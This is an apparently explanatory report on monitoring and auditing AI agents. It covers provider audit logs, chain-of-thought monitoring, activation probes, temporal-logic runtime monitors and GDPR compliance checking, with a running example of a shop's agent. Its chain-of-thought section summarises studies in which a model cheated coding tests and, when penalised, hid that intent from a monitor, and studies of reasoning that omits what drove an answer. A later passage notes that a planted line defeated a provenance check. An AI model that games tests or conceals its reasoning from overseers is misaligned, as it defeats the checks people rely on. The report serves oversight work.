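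Anthropic's Activity Feed lists events such as logins, new chats, file uploads and changes by administrators, and is separate from the text of prompts and replies, which it does not contain. According to Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration*, an event becomes available within one minute and stays available for six years. Recording starts when the customer first enables the interface, and earlier events cannot be recovered. The customer can turn the interface off, which stops almost all recording, but the feed still records who turned it off and when.

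Other parts of the interface return the text, but only for Claude Enterprise, the version for large companies. They provide chats, files, and transcripts of sessions in products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ* says that a transcript contains the user's prompts, the model's text, and tool calls with their results. By default, the interface cuts each tool input and each text entry in a result to 10,000 bytes, but a customer can request up to about one megabyte. An auditor who keeps the default might miss a customer list in the middle of a long file.

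Anthropic publishes an unusually long list of what the interface leaves out:

- prompts and replies from applications that call the model with an API key, which would include the shop's agent
- Claude Code sessions that run through another company's cloud platform
- the model's reasoning, images, and the definitions of the tools it could use
- the system prompt of sessions on users' own machines
- anything on a user's machine that never reached Anthropic, such as a file the model did not read

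How long a record is kept depends on its type. Transcripts of sessions on users' machines are kept for six years unless the customer sets its own period. Chats and files are kept indefinitely by default, and the shortest period a customer can set is 30 days, according to Anthropic's training material. But employees can delete their own chats at any time. The interface still lists a deleted chat, with the time of deletion, but no longer returns its content. A compliance team that exports once a month would lose the content of any chat an employee deleted between exports, so Anthropic advises customers with a duty to preserve records to copy the content as they go.

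Even a carefully run export can miss events or contain duplicates. The feed may deliver the same event twice after a failed request, which could mislead a monitor that counts events. An event indexed after the customer's program has read that hour never appears in a later hour, so the program can miss it. Anthropic tells customers to overlap their reading windows by a few minutes and to discard duplicates by their identifiers. The interface provides no total count or checksum, so a customer who wants to show that an export was complete has to log where each run started and ended and how many records it returned.

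Microsoft automatically writes an audit record whenever somebody uses Copilot, its family of AI assistants. The record includes the user, the time, the model's name and version, and every file or email that Copilot opened to answer. It identifies each message by number but doesn't contain the text. It also includes some findings from Microsoft's own detectors, such as whether a prompt tried to bypass the safety rules or whether a file contained hidden instructions for the model. Customers can't check those findings from the audit record alone.

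The same limit applies to agents that companies build in Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Microsoft says the audit records for these agents include an identifier for the transcript but not its text. If the shop had built its customer-service agent there, the log would record that a conversation took place and which resources the agent used, but an auditor would have to get the reply about the courier from somewhere else.

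A second Microsoft interface exports the interactions themselves. According to Microsoft's reference page, it returns users' prompts and Copilot's responses, except those from personal accounts and from AI features that don't save their history. But Collab365's *Copilot log access now needs the interaction API*, a second-hand summary for administrators, says that it does not return the full text of responses. Microsoft's page is the more direct source, but it describes a test version that may change. In *Microsoft Blocks Graph Access to Non-IPM Folders* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026), a practitioner used the production version in June 2026 to count a month of his own interactions by application. He found that it worked, but that the hard part was understanding what the records contain. A company that needs the full text as evidence can run a trial export first to check whether it is included.

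Microsoft's audit log is also the slowest of the three. *Search the audit log* gives a typical delay of 60 to 90 minutes for core services such as email and Teams, but other services may take longer, and Microsoft guarantees no specific time. The standard version keeps records for 180 days. The premium version keeps records from four services for a year. Copilot is not one of them, so its records also expire after 180 days by default, though premium customers can extend retention to as long as ten years.

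The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, which is 181 to 184 days. A deployer that relied on the default log's 180 days would therefore delete its records one to four days too early.

### Zero-retention contracts

Some customers don't want the provider to keep their text. OpenAI may store API inputs and outputs for up to 30 days to run the service and detect abuse, according to a clause reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. Customers with a qualifying use can ask for zero data retention on eligible parts of the service, which means the provider doesn't store the text after processing it.

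A zero-retention contract rules out a later log audit on the provider's side. If the shop discovers in November that its agent may have recited erased addresses in October, the provider has no conversations to search. Anthropic also excludes zero-retention sessions from the transcripts it offers through its compliance interface. The provider could technically still check a reply while generating it, because the text has to be in memory then. It could keep the verdict without keeping the text, but nobody could later compare the verdict with the text it was based on.

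The contract binds the provider, but the deployer can still keep its own records. In practice, this means all the evidence has to come from the application code, the gateway and the tool interceptor. A deployer that signs such a contract and leaves OpenTelemetry's text fields at their default setting would have no copy of the conversations anywhere. It should also check where its own telemetry goes, since a gateway that sends full messages to an outside analytics company undoes much of the privacy the contract was meant to provide.

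### Written chain of thought

Besides the conversation, the provider can observe the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that many current models write out before they answer. Providers often withhold this text or release only a summary, and Anthropic leaves it out of every compliance transcript. A deployer may still learn how long the reasoning was, because the OpenTelemetry conventions include a field for the number of reasoning tokens.

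A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning can sometimes tell a mistake from a deliberate act. Suppose the shop's agent repeats the erased address in a reply. Its reasoning might show that it overlooked the deletion request, or that it noticed the request and decided a quick reply mattered more. The reply breaks the rule either way, but the shop would fix the two problems differently.

The evidence that reading a model's reasoning helps a monitor comes mostly from tests on coding. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) studied an OpenAI model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A second language model, used as a monitor, caught 95% of the cases when it could read the reasoning and 60% when it saw only the actions and outputs. The team then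 penalised the first model during training whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. Under strong pressure of this kind, the model kept cheating but its reasoning no longer revealed it. A provider that trains its models to keep signs of misbehaviour out of their reasoning may therefore remove the evidence that a monitor depends on.

Even without such pressure, the written reasoning may not reflect what drives the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of such cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.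 A lack of suspicious reasoning is therefore poor evidence that nothing suspicious influenced the answer.

The result may understate how useful the reasoning is to a monitor on harder tasks. A model can follow a hint to a multiple-choice answer without writing anything down, but on a long task it often needs the written steps as working memory, and those steps are more likely to reveal what it is doing. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) supports this. It measured how well a monitor could predict properties of a model's behaviour from its reasoning, and found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Most of the leading models it tested were fairly but not perfectly monitorable, and further reinforcement learning (training by reward) had not materially reduced monitorability at the scale used at the time.

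That finding may not hold for later models. In *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI reports decreased monitorability. A provider that cites chain-of-thought monitoring as a safeguard should therefore give figures for the model version it serves. For a compliance record, reasoning is most useful as a source of leads. An admission in the reasoning is worth investigating, but reasoning that shows no sign of a breach should not override evidence of one in the reply or a tool call.

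### Activation probes

A language model computes its output through a stack of layers. At each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, its activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads this list and estimates whether the text has some property, such as deception or dangerous chemistry. The simplest kind calculates

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here h is the list of activations for one token at one layer, and w is a list of weights of the same length. The dot product w · h multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the results. The number b shifts this total, and σ converts the result to a score p between 0 and 1. Developers run texts with and without the property through the model, then adjust w and b until the scores separate the two groups. The monitor raises an alarm when p, usually averaged over many tokens, exceeds a threshold.

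A probe needs almost no extra computation because the model produces h anyway. In a model with 70 billion parameters and 8,192 activations per layer, the probe adds about 8,000 multiplications per token to the roughly 70 billion the model already performs. A separate language model that rereads the conversation needs far more computation.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a system that blocks help with weapons and similar dangers by combining probes with classifiers that read the text. A first stage that needs little computing checks all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. The complete system needed 40 times less computing than the baseline classifier. It refused 0.05% of production traffic. Very little of that traffic is likely to be dangerous, so most of those refusals were probably false alarms.

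The paper measured detection by having testers attack the system rather than by using a fixed test set. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, they found no single method that got the model to answer all eight forbidden questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. This is strong evidence about determined misuse in one narrow field, but it doesn't show how often the system would miss ordinary breaches of a business rule.

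In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the open model Llama 3.3 70B and tested them on scenarios where the model deceived someone, for instance by hiding insider trading. At a threshold where 1% of ordinary, unrelated chats triggered an alarm, the probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers still judged this insufficient as a robust defence.

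When breaches are rare, a false alarm rate of 1% means that most alarms are false. If one reply in 1,000 were deceptive, 100,000 replies would include 100 deceptive ones, and the probe would catch nearly all of them. It would also flag about 1,000 honest replies, so only about one alarm in eleven would be real. The 0.05% rate that Cunningham and colleagues report is 20 times lower, which justifies adding a second, more careful stage.

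Probes can also fail on text unlike their training examples. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that existing designs performed poorly when inputs changed from short to long. They improved the results with new designs and more varied training data. Agents produce long inputs because every tool result adds to the text, so deployers should ask whether the provider tested its probe on sessions as long as theirs.

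The shop's larger obstacle is getting access to the model's activations, which providers of closed models don't normally offer. A probe for "customer data mentioned" would need that access as well as its own training examples. The shop could build one if it ran an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, on its own computers. It would probably store the probe's scores rather than the activations, because a single layer of the 70-billion-parameter model produces about 8 megabytes of activations for a 500-token reply, at two bytes per number. An auditor with the same parameters and the full logged text could recompute the scores, but with a closed model the auditor would have to trust the scores the provider reported.

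## How is a rule checked against a sequence of events?

After software records an agent's messages and tool calls, a monitor checks whether their order breaks a rule. A well-established method is to write the rule as a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL) and update the formula after every event. This step doesn't need a language model, and if the events are labeled correctly, anyone who runs the same formula on the same sequence of events gets the same verdict.

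Checking only an agent's final answer would miss breaches of procedure. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework that scores agents' tool calls with temporal logic, gives an example of two runs that end with the same answer. In the first, the agent searches for files and reads them before answering, which satisfies all three of the example's rules. In the second, it answers without looking anything up, which breaks all three.

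### The erasure rule as a formula

LTL formulas consist of propositions, which are statements that are either true or false at each event. The shop's erasure rule needs two. *Erasure* is true when the customer asks for erasure, and *mention* is true when the agent mentions that customer's data. LTL combines propositions with the usual connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), and adds operators for time:

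| Formula | Read as | True at an event if |
|---|---|---|
| ○A | next A | A is true at the following event |
| □A | always A | A is true at this event and at every later one |
| ◇A | eventually A | A is true at this event or at some later one |
| A U B | A until B | B is true at this event or at some later one, and A is true at every event before that |

"Until" has a stricter meaning in LTL than in English. Alamdari and colleagues give the example of a rule against shipping a product before the customer's payment is confirmed. The formula ¬ship U paid forbids early shipping, but it also requires the payment to arrive eventually, so the formula is left unfulfilled if the customer abandons the basket. A shop that only wants to forbid early shipping would write (¬ship U paid) ∨ □¬ship.

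The erasure rule is

□(erasure → ○□¬mention)

In words, whenever the customer asks for erasure, the agent must not mention the customer's data at the next event or any later one.

The effect of the ○ depends on what counts as one event. If every message is a separate event, the customer's request and the agent's reply never occur in the same event, so the rule would mean the same without the ○. But in the formal model that Alamdari and colleagues use, each step pairs an input with the model's output. The customer's request and the reply "I'll delete 12 Mill Lane from our records" then belong to the same step. The formula allows that reply with the ○ and forbids it without. The shop could want either, so somebody has to choose before writing the formula.

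### Verdicts on an unfinished trace

LTL defines truth for infinite traces, but a monitor has only the beginning of one. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007) therefore defines the three verdicts by how the trace could continue. The verdict is "violated" if no continuation satisfies the formula, "satisfied" if every continuation does, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

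The shipping rule can reach all three verdicts. It is inconclusive until the customer pays or the shop ships, violated if the shop ships first, and permanently satisfied if the customer pays first. Some rules, such as "the agent must eventually answer every refund request", remain inconclusive no matter how long the trace gets.

### Working through the shop's trace

A program can't list every possible continuation, but it can rewrite the formula after each event so that the new formula describes what the rest of the trace must satisfy. The technique is called progression. Bauer and Falcone (2011), in *Decentralised LTL monitoring*, give a rule for each operator. Let P(A, σ) be the result of progressing formula A through an event at which the propositions in the set σ are true. Then:

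- P(p, σ) is true if the proposition p is in σ, and false otherwise.
- P(¬A, σ) = ¬P(A, σ)
- P(A ∨ B, σ) = P(A, σ) ∨ P(B, σ), and likewise for ∧
- P(○A, σ) = A
- P(□A, σ) = P(A, σ) ∧ □A
- P(◇A, σ) = P(A, σ) ∨ ◇A
- P(A U B, σ) = P(B, σ) ∨ (P(A, σ) ∧ (A U B))

The formula □A ("always A") holds if A holds now and □A holds for the rest of the trace. The formula A → B is shorthand for ¬A ∨ B, so it needs no rule of its own.

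The table below applies these rules to a shortened version of the session about the parcel and the jacket.

| Event | True propositions | What the rest of the trace must satisfy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent looks up the order | None | □(erasure → ○□¬mention) | Inconclusive |
| 2. The customer asks for erasure | erasure | □¬mention ∧ □(erasure → ○□¬mention) | Inconclusive |
| 3. The agent replies that returns are free | None | □¬mention ∧ □(erasure → ○□¬mention) | Inconclusive |
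| 4. The agent replies that a courier can collect the jacket from 12 Mill Lane | mention | false | Violated |

At event 1, *erasure* is false, so the part in brackets is true whatever follows it, and the original rule carries over unchanged. The result would be the same if the agent had mentioned the address at this point, so the monitor doesn't flag mentions before the request.

At event 2, *erasure* is true. The bracketed part now depends on ○□¬mention, and progression removes the ○ because the next event is about to arrive. This adds a new obligation, □¬mention, to the original rule. (The new obligation implies the original rule, so a program with good simplification would keep only □¬mention.)

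Event 3 changes nothing. At event 4, *mention* is true, so ¬mention is false. This makes the conjunction false, and no later event can make it true again.

The formula changed at events 2 and 4, and these two events are the witness. Event 2 created the obligation and event 4 broke it.

The trace also shows that some labelling mistakes do more damage than others. If the labeller misses the mention at event 4, the obligation stays in place and the monitor can still catch the next mention. If it misses the request at event 2, the obligation never takes effect, and every later mention passes.

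### Progression compared with automata

Most runtime monitors instead use an automaton, which is a fixed set of states with a table of moves between them. The erasure rule needs three states: no request yet, request received, and rule broken. Bauer and colleagues show how to generate the smallest possible automaton from any LTL formula and prove that it reports each verdict as early as possible.

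*Sampling-based Decentralized Monitoring for Networked Embedded Systems* (2013) notes that progression, which rewrites the formula, takes more computation than following an automaton but lets the operator change the rule while the monitor is running. The formula can also grow. *On the Monitoring of Decentralized Specifications Semantics, Properties, Analysis, and Simulation* (2018) gives the example of □true, which a program without simplification rewrites as true ∧ □true, adding another "true" at every event. According to Bauer and Falcone, a few simplification rules usually prevent this in practice.

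Alamdari and colleagues chose progression for language models because it keeps each rule in readable form. A reviewer can see from the remaining formula which obligations are still open, and the deployer can add or remove a rule without rebuilding an automaton. The extra computation is small compared with that of running a language model.

Progression also sometimes misses a verdict that an automaton would give. Suppose the shop adds a rule that the agent must read the delivery address back to the customer at some point (◇mention). If the customer asks for erasure before the agent has done so, the remaining formula contains both □¬mention and ◇mention, which cannot both be satisfied. An automaton built from the combined rules would report the violation at once. Progression checks each part separately, so it stays inconclusive, possibly until the session ends.

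Bauer and Falcone's 2011 theorem doesn't allow for such cases. Alamdari and colleagues cite a later version of the paper that does, in which Bauer and Falcone argue that these cases rarely occur in real specifications. They may be more common in company policies, because different departments write the policies and can easily contradict each other.

### TRAC

Alamdari and colleagues built their monitor, TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance), around progression. At each step, it works as follows:

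1. The language model receives an input and produces an output.
2. The labeller reads the history so far and returns the set of true propositions.
3. TRAC progresses the formula with this set.
4. If the formula has changed, TRAC adds the step and the new formula to the witness.
5. TRAC reports "violated" if the formula is now false, "satisfied" if it is now true, and "not violated or satisfied yet" otherwise.

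The soundness theorem follows directly from the soundness of progression. It guarantees that TRAC's final verdicts are correct if its labels are perfect, but not that the formula expresses what the shop meant. The researchers warn that a suitable formula may be hard to find when the original rule is vague.

Once the basic version of TRAC has reported a violation, it repeats that verdict forever. Another version returns to the original formula after each final verdict, so that a company can count violations.

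After event 4, this reset returns the monitor to the original erasure rule, □(erasure → ○□¬mention), and loses the obligation that the customer's request created. If the agent mentions 12 Mill Lane again at event 5, the monitor reports nothing. A shop that used the reset version to count breaches would count too few. It could avoid this by restoring the obligation, rather than the original rule, after each violation.

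### TRAC against model judges

The simplest alternative to a formal monitor is to give the log and the rules to a language model and ask it to find the violations. Alamdari and colleagues compared this with TRAC on logs from three simulated environments. In the first, agents planned truck deliveries for 20 packages under 27 rules, such as "package 2 should be delivered before package 1". In the second, they cooked a meal in a text-based game, and in the third, they did a science experiment with a thermometer.

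The researchers instructed the agents to follow the rules, but the agents sometimes broke them. Four kinds of auditor then examined the logs:

- a model judge with only the log and the rules in plain English
- a judge that also had examples of compliance and violation for each rule
- a judge that had the examples and the correct labels for every step
- TRAC, with a language model as its labeller

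The researchers used F1 to score each auditor's findings of both satisfactions and violations over 40 runs. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of reported findings that are correct and recall is the share of actual cases that the auditor found. If a log contains 10 violations and an auditor reports 8, of which 6 are real, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 is about 0.67.

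TRAC scored highest in all three environments. Even small models working as TRAC's labellers did better than the largest models working as judges, and small models are much cheaper to run. Giving the judges correct labels didn't reliably improve their scores, which suggests that they struggled to reason about the order of events as well as to recognise what had happened. The models tested included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are well behind current models.

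The comparison favours TRAC in one respect. The researchers used TRAC's own output with perfect labels as the right answers, so TRAC with a model labeller could lose points only for its labels, while a judge could lose points for any disagreement with TRAC's logic, even if the judge was right. For example, the researchers translated the cooking and science rules into LTL by hand, and if they had mistranslated one, a judge that read the English correctly would have been marked wrong.

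The reset could have had a similar effect. One of the logistics rules allows a truck to load package 1 at most once. If an agent loads it three times, a careful reader would report the second and third loadings. With the obvious translation into LTL, the reset version reports only the second, because after the reset it counts the third loading as the first. A judge that correctly reported the third would have lost precision. This matters only in logs where an agent broke the same rule repeatedly.

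### How models cope with long gaps and many rules

A second set of experiments avoids these problems because the researchers generated traces, half of which satisfied a formula, and asked the judges for one verdict on each complete trace. A judge that guessed would be right half the time. Each event was a sentence about a random animal, shape, colour and number, so recognising the facts was trivial and only the reasoning about order was difficult.

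The simple formula was ◇(A ∧ ○◇B), which means that A happens at some point and B happens later. The complex formula was a branching tree with 16 paths, each of which required a series of events in a particular order. The researchers tested each setting on 40 samples across 10 random seeds and varied one factor at a time:

| Factor | Simple formula | Complex formula |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the relevant events, from 1 to 1,000 steps | Smaller models declined from a gap of about 10 and fell almost to chance; the leading models stayed accurate | The leading models declined too; smaller models fell to chance |
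| Number of rules to judge at once, from 1 to 20 | Accuracy fell, notably for smaller models | The leading models also declined |
| Number of facts per step | Smaller models declined; the leading models stayed accurate | The leading models declined too |

The wording of the rule made little difference to accuracy. Across seven kinds of rule, no wording was reliably better than the others, whether it was informal English, precise English, or precise English with the LTL formula attached.

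A session breaks the shop's erasure rule exactly when ◇(erasure ∧ ○◇mention) is true. This is the simple formula that was tested, with A as the erasure request and B as the mention. The leading models could still recognise this pattern when the two events were 1,000 steps apart. If the shop had only this rule and clear labels, a leading model would probably judge most sessions correctly. The case for a formal monitor is stronger for a company that has dozens of rules or can only afford a small model.

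The judges had to answer by reading, without tools. A model that could write and run a short program could search the trace for A and then for B, and its accuracy would hardly depend on the gap between them. That program would in effect be a monitor, which an auditor could keep and inspect. Alamdari and colleagues suggest model-written monitors for future work. They didn't run TRAC on the synthetic traces because it makes no mistakes there when the labels are correct. The experiments therefore measure how unaided models fail, and the evidence for TRAC's advantage on these traces is the proof.

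### Rules about particular people and deadlines

The propositions *erasure* and *mention* don't record which customer they concern. This doesn't matter in a chat with one person. But if an agent handles a shared inbox and Alice has asked for erasure, the formula would also forbid the agent from mentioning Bob's address.

Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) solves this by letting propositions take arguments and adding time limits to the operators. *From Complex Event Processing to Simple Event Processing* (2017) explains that MonPoly, a monitor for this logic, treats each event as a small database that a formula can query. The shop could write □(erasure(s) → ○□¬mention(s)) for every customer s. If it promised to delete data within 30 days, it could add □(erasure(s) → ◇[0, 30 days] deleted(s)). The time limit means the monitor can report a violation on day 31, instead of the promise staying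 inconclusive forever.

Such rules need richer traces than most agents produce. When Kekatos and colleagues replayed published agent runs through MonPoly, they found that the collections of runs rarely recorded approvals and never recorded timestamps. If a trace records no approvals, a rule such as "no payment without earlier approval" flags every payment. Rules that used the origin of data told good runs from bad more accurately, where the trace contained that information. But a single line planted by an attacker defeated a simple check of this kind on 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The researchers propose a standard trace format with twelve fields to close some of these gaps.

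### Four data-protection rules in C-Trace

*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) applies the approach to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Its system, C-Trace, records six kinds of event: user messages, assistant messages, tool calls, tool results, consents and erasures. It labels each event with the categories of personal data involved, such as an email address or a date of birth, and the purposes the event serves.

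C-Trace has a separate event type for consent and records it only when the application's own consent mechanism reports it, for instance after the customer ticks a box. If a customer writes "I already agreed to marketing yesterday," C-Trace records that as a user message rather than as consent.

Each deployment has a policy that lists the permitted purposes, the data needed for each, and the purpose of each tool. In the retail example, support may use an email address and an order number, and marketing may use only an email address. C-Trace then checks four rules, which the researchers call predicates:

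- Consent: an event that processes personal data needs an earlier consent for the same purpose, unless the policy exempts that purpose as a legitimate interest.
- Purpose limitation: every purpose of an event must be on the policy's list.
- Data minimisation: a tool call may carry only data that at least one of its purposes needs.
- Erasure: after an erasure event for a person, no later event may disclose that person's identifier.

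Only the consent and erasure rules depend on earlier events. The researchers' example of an erasure breach has the same structure as the shop's. In both, the witness consists of an erasure and a later disclosure (events 9 and 11 in the researchers' trace). Their example identifies the person by email address, so the shop would also have to count a postal address as an identifier.

Formal rules make omissions in a policy easier to find. The consent formula, as written, requires only that the person consented at some earlier event. But the GDPR lets people withdraw consent, and a customer who agreed to marketing in the morning and withdrew at noon would still satisfy the formula in the afternoon. A deployer could fix this by also requiring that no withdrawal has followed the latest consent. The researchers describe their rules as one reasonable reading of the law and let deployers replace them.

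### One policy in three languages

Kahani and colleagues wrote the same policy in three languages. The Python version runs inside the agent's loop and can block an event. The Rego version uses the language of Open Policy Agent, an open-source program that many companies use to control access to their systems. An outside auditor can run this version on a stored trace with the standard program. The MFOTL version allows a further check with MonPoly.

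The rules apply to all future events in a trace, but the monitor has to evaluate them while the trace is still growing. The researchers therefore rewrote each rule as a pattern that refers to earlier events. For erasure, the pattern is a mention of a person whose erasure is already in the trace. The monitor only has to remember who has asked for erasure, and it reports every later mention of them, so it avoids the problem that TRAC's reset creates.

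The Python and MonPoly versions gave the same verdicts on all 400 traces that the researchers compared, and the Python and Rego versions agreed on all 720. This is good evidence that the three programs implement the same policy. It doesn't show that the policy is right or that the traces are accurate, because all three programs use the same labels. If the labeller overlooks 12 Mill Lane, none of the three programs will detect it.

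An auditor also has to know which trace to replay. C-Trace keeps an accepted trace, from which it removes blocked events, and an audit trace, which records every event along with the monitor's decisions. If the monitor worked, replaying the accepted trace should reveal no violations. The audit trace shows what the agent tried to do.

### What the four case studies measured

The researchers tested C-Trace on four agents: a retail assistant (Shopper), an airline assistant (Airline), an assistant for clinical records (MedAgent) and a bank's onboarding assistant (FinAssist). Each ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. They tested each agent on 400 dialogues designed to provoke a violation, 100 per rule, and 100 harmless ones. They set up the agents not to refuse requests, so that the model's own refusals would not improve the monitor's results.

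In a separate test, the researchers added errors to the labels. They deleted each data category from the monitor's view of an event with 10% probability and counted the violations the monitor missed. To measure false alarms, they added wrong categories to harmless dialogues at the same rate. In each pair of figures below, the first is the share of provoking dialogues in which the unmonitored agent broke the rule, and the second is the share of those violations that C-Trace missed when categories were deleted. The last column gives false alarms when wrong categories were added.

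| Agent | Consent | Purpose | Minimisation | Erasure | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopper | 100% / 5% | 59% / 0% | 90% / 3% | 50% / 2% | 16% |
| Airline | 68% / 7% | 49% / 0% | 89% / 2% | 32% / 3% | 8% |
| MedAgent | 50% / 10% | 73% / 0% | 85% / 2% | 40% / 12% | 2% |
| FinAssist | 100% / 10% | 58% / 0% | 42% / 2% | 48% / 0% | 0% |

With 10% noise, at most 12% of the provoked violations went undetected, and at most 16% of the harmless dialogues raised a false alarm. The 12% is rough because it represents about five of the 40 dialogues in which MedAgent broke the erasure rule.

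The noise explains most of the misses. If a marketing call carries only an email address, deleting that label hides the violation, so the monitor should miss about 10% of such calls. If the call carries two categories and either would reveal the violation, the monitor misses it only when both labels are deleted, which happens 1% of the time. The measured rates for consent and minimisation are roughly in this range. The rates for purpose limitation are zero because the researchers didn't add noise to the purpose labels.

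Real labellers also make systematic mistakes, which are harder for the monitor to handle than random ones. A labeller that doesn't recognise "your place on Mill Lane" as an address will probably miss it every time, whereas if the errors are random, the monitor may still catch a later mention. When the researchers raised the deletion rate to 50%, the monitor missed up to 60% of erasure violations and 53% of consent violations.

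A comparison with Microsoft Presidio, a tool that recognises personal data in single messages, shows the value of keeping a record of earlier events. Presidio greatly reduced violations of the minimisation rule in most settings. But in three of the four case studies, erasure violations were as frequent with Presidio as with no monitor, because it had no record of the customer's request. C-Trace's rule checks took a median of only 1.8 microseconds per event, so almost all the time and expense of a real deployment would come from the labelling.

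### Why perfect labels gave a perfect score

With perfect labels, C-Trace let none of the provoked violations through and raised no false alarms. Kahani and colleagues acknowledge that the first result holds "by construction". The monitor blocks any event that breaks one of the four rules, and a separate program then searches the accepted trace for violations using nearly the same checks. To check consent, for example, the program looks for marketing calls without an earlier marketing consent, which the monitor has already blocked.

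*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) proves a result of this kind for another system. If a trace is compliant and the system adds only tool calls that keep it compliant, the trace remains compliant after each addition. The proof doesn't depend on an experiment, but an experiment can add evidence that the program contains no serious bugs and that events don't bypass the monitor. C-Trace's perfect score is useful evidence of both in a laboratory setting.

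The absence of false alarms is somewhat more informative, because it shows that the researchers' policies were broad enough to allow the ordinary requests they tried, including some in which customers volunteered sensitive data. But the researchers wrote both the policies and the requests, and a real shop's customers would ask for things its policy didn't anticipate.

To check whether the four rules match the law, the researchers gave GPT-4o mini the text of the GDPR articles, without their own rules or code, and asked it to assess 251 dialogues that the checking program had marked as violations. It classified 88% of them as violations too. This is weak support, since GPT-4o mini is a small language model rather than a lawyer, and it also ran the agents. Agreement was 100% for erasure but only 71% for consent. On consent, the researchers say it is unclear when a company needs a customer's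 permission to reuse a support channel for another purpose.

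## How does free text become facts that a monitor can check?

Since monitors such as TRAC and C-Trace depend on correct labels, much of the difficulty in monitoring a language model lies in the labeller. Developers can choose from four kinds:

| Kind of labeller | How it could find a mention of the customer's address | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching and typed fields | Compares the reply, or a field in a tool call, with the address on file | Cheap, fast and repeatable | Misses paraphrases |
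| Fixed-category classifier | Flags "personal data", if that is one of its categories | Fast, and accurate within its categories | Needs new training for each new category |
| General model used as a judge | Answers a written question about the reply | Accepts any rule immediately | Slow with many rules; error rates vary widely |
| Verifier for written criteria | Answers many written questions at once | Fast with many rules; gives a verdict on each | Needs training examples from the deployer's own field |

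### Patterns and typed fields

A typed field is a part of a tool call that always holds the same kind of data, such as a customer number or an amount of money. Ordinary code can read facts directly from such a field. To estimate how many rules this would cover, Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, studied policies for three simulated agents: a customer-service agent, a voice assistant in a car and an assistant for medical records. They judged that code could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant requirements, or 74%. Of those 93, 88 needed only simple checks, such as whether the person cancelling a ticket is its holder.

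The 74% probably doesn't apply to companies with vaguer policies. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent security and safety and found only seven that stated checkable rules. The share also varied between agents, from 17 of 18 requirements for the car assistant to 34 of 57 for the medical one. The researchers had a language model write the medical assistant's policy.

The requirements that code couldn't enforce concerned tone, made-up information, the order of steps in a procedure, and common sense. For example, one policy forbids the agent to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and code can't determine whether a message counts as asking. Hong and colleagues suggest a cruder rule that code can check, which blocks the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". The tool would stay blocked for a customer who wrote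 "I want something back for this delay".

### Fixed-category classifiers

Classifiers such as Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard sort text into a small set of harm categories, typically 6 to 14 according to Pitis and colleagues. They can be more accurate than flexible labellers on the categories they were trained on. In a test on harmful replies, Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 85.4, against 82.6 for the verifier that Pitis and colleagues built. But Qwen3Guard was trained on over a million safety examples, while the verifier was trained on 10,000 for that task.

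No standard classifier has a category for "this customer has asked for erasure". The shop would have to collect examples and train its own classifier, then do the same for its next rule. Activation probes have the same limitation because developers must train a separate probe for each fact.

### General models as judges

A deployer can instead describe the rule to a general language model and ask whether a message or tool call breaks it. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) measured how often models used as judges in this way are wrong. They had an agent make tool calls in simulated company databases without telling it the policy, then labelled each call as compliant or not. Their main test had 1,070 episodes, half of which contained a violation. Every violation used a permitted tool, so a judge had to check details such as the amount of a transfer or the owner of a record.

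| Judge | Violating episodes it let through | Compliant episodes it wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.5% | 5.2% |
| GPT-6-luna | 16.6% | 15.1% |
| Phi-4 | 15.0% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19.6% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training on this task | 8.2% | 7.5% |

Neither column means much without the other. The judges could also issue milder warnings that didn't block the call. When Shang and colleagues counted the untrained Qwen model's warnings as blocks, the model let through only 3.2% of violating episodes but wrongly blocked 14.6% of compliant ones. With a simpler prompt, the same model let 24.5% through and wrongly blocked 10.7%.

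Training on one set of environments may not carry over to others. On 180 cases from a different simulator, the trained model missed 2% of violations but blocked 48% of compliant calls.

General judges become expensive when there are many rules. A judge that gives one verdict on the whole list can be fast, but the deployer doesn't learn which rule the agent broke. Getting a verdict on each rule requires either a separate request per rule or a long answer. *DynaGuard* (2025) introduced smaller models that accept a deployer's own rules, along with DynaBench, a test of such models.

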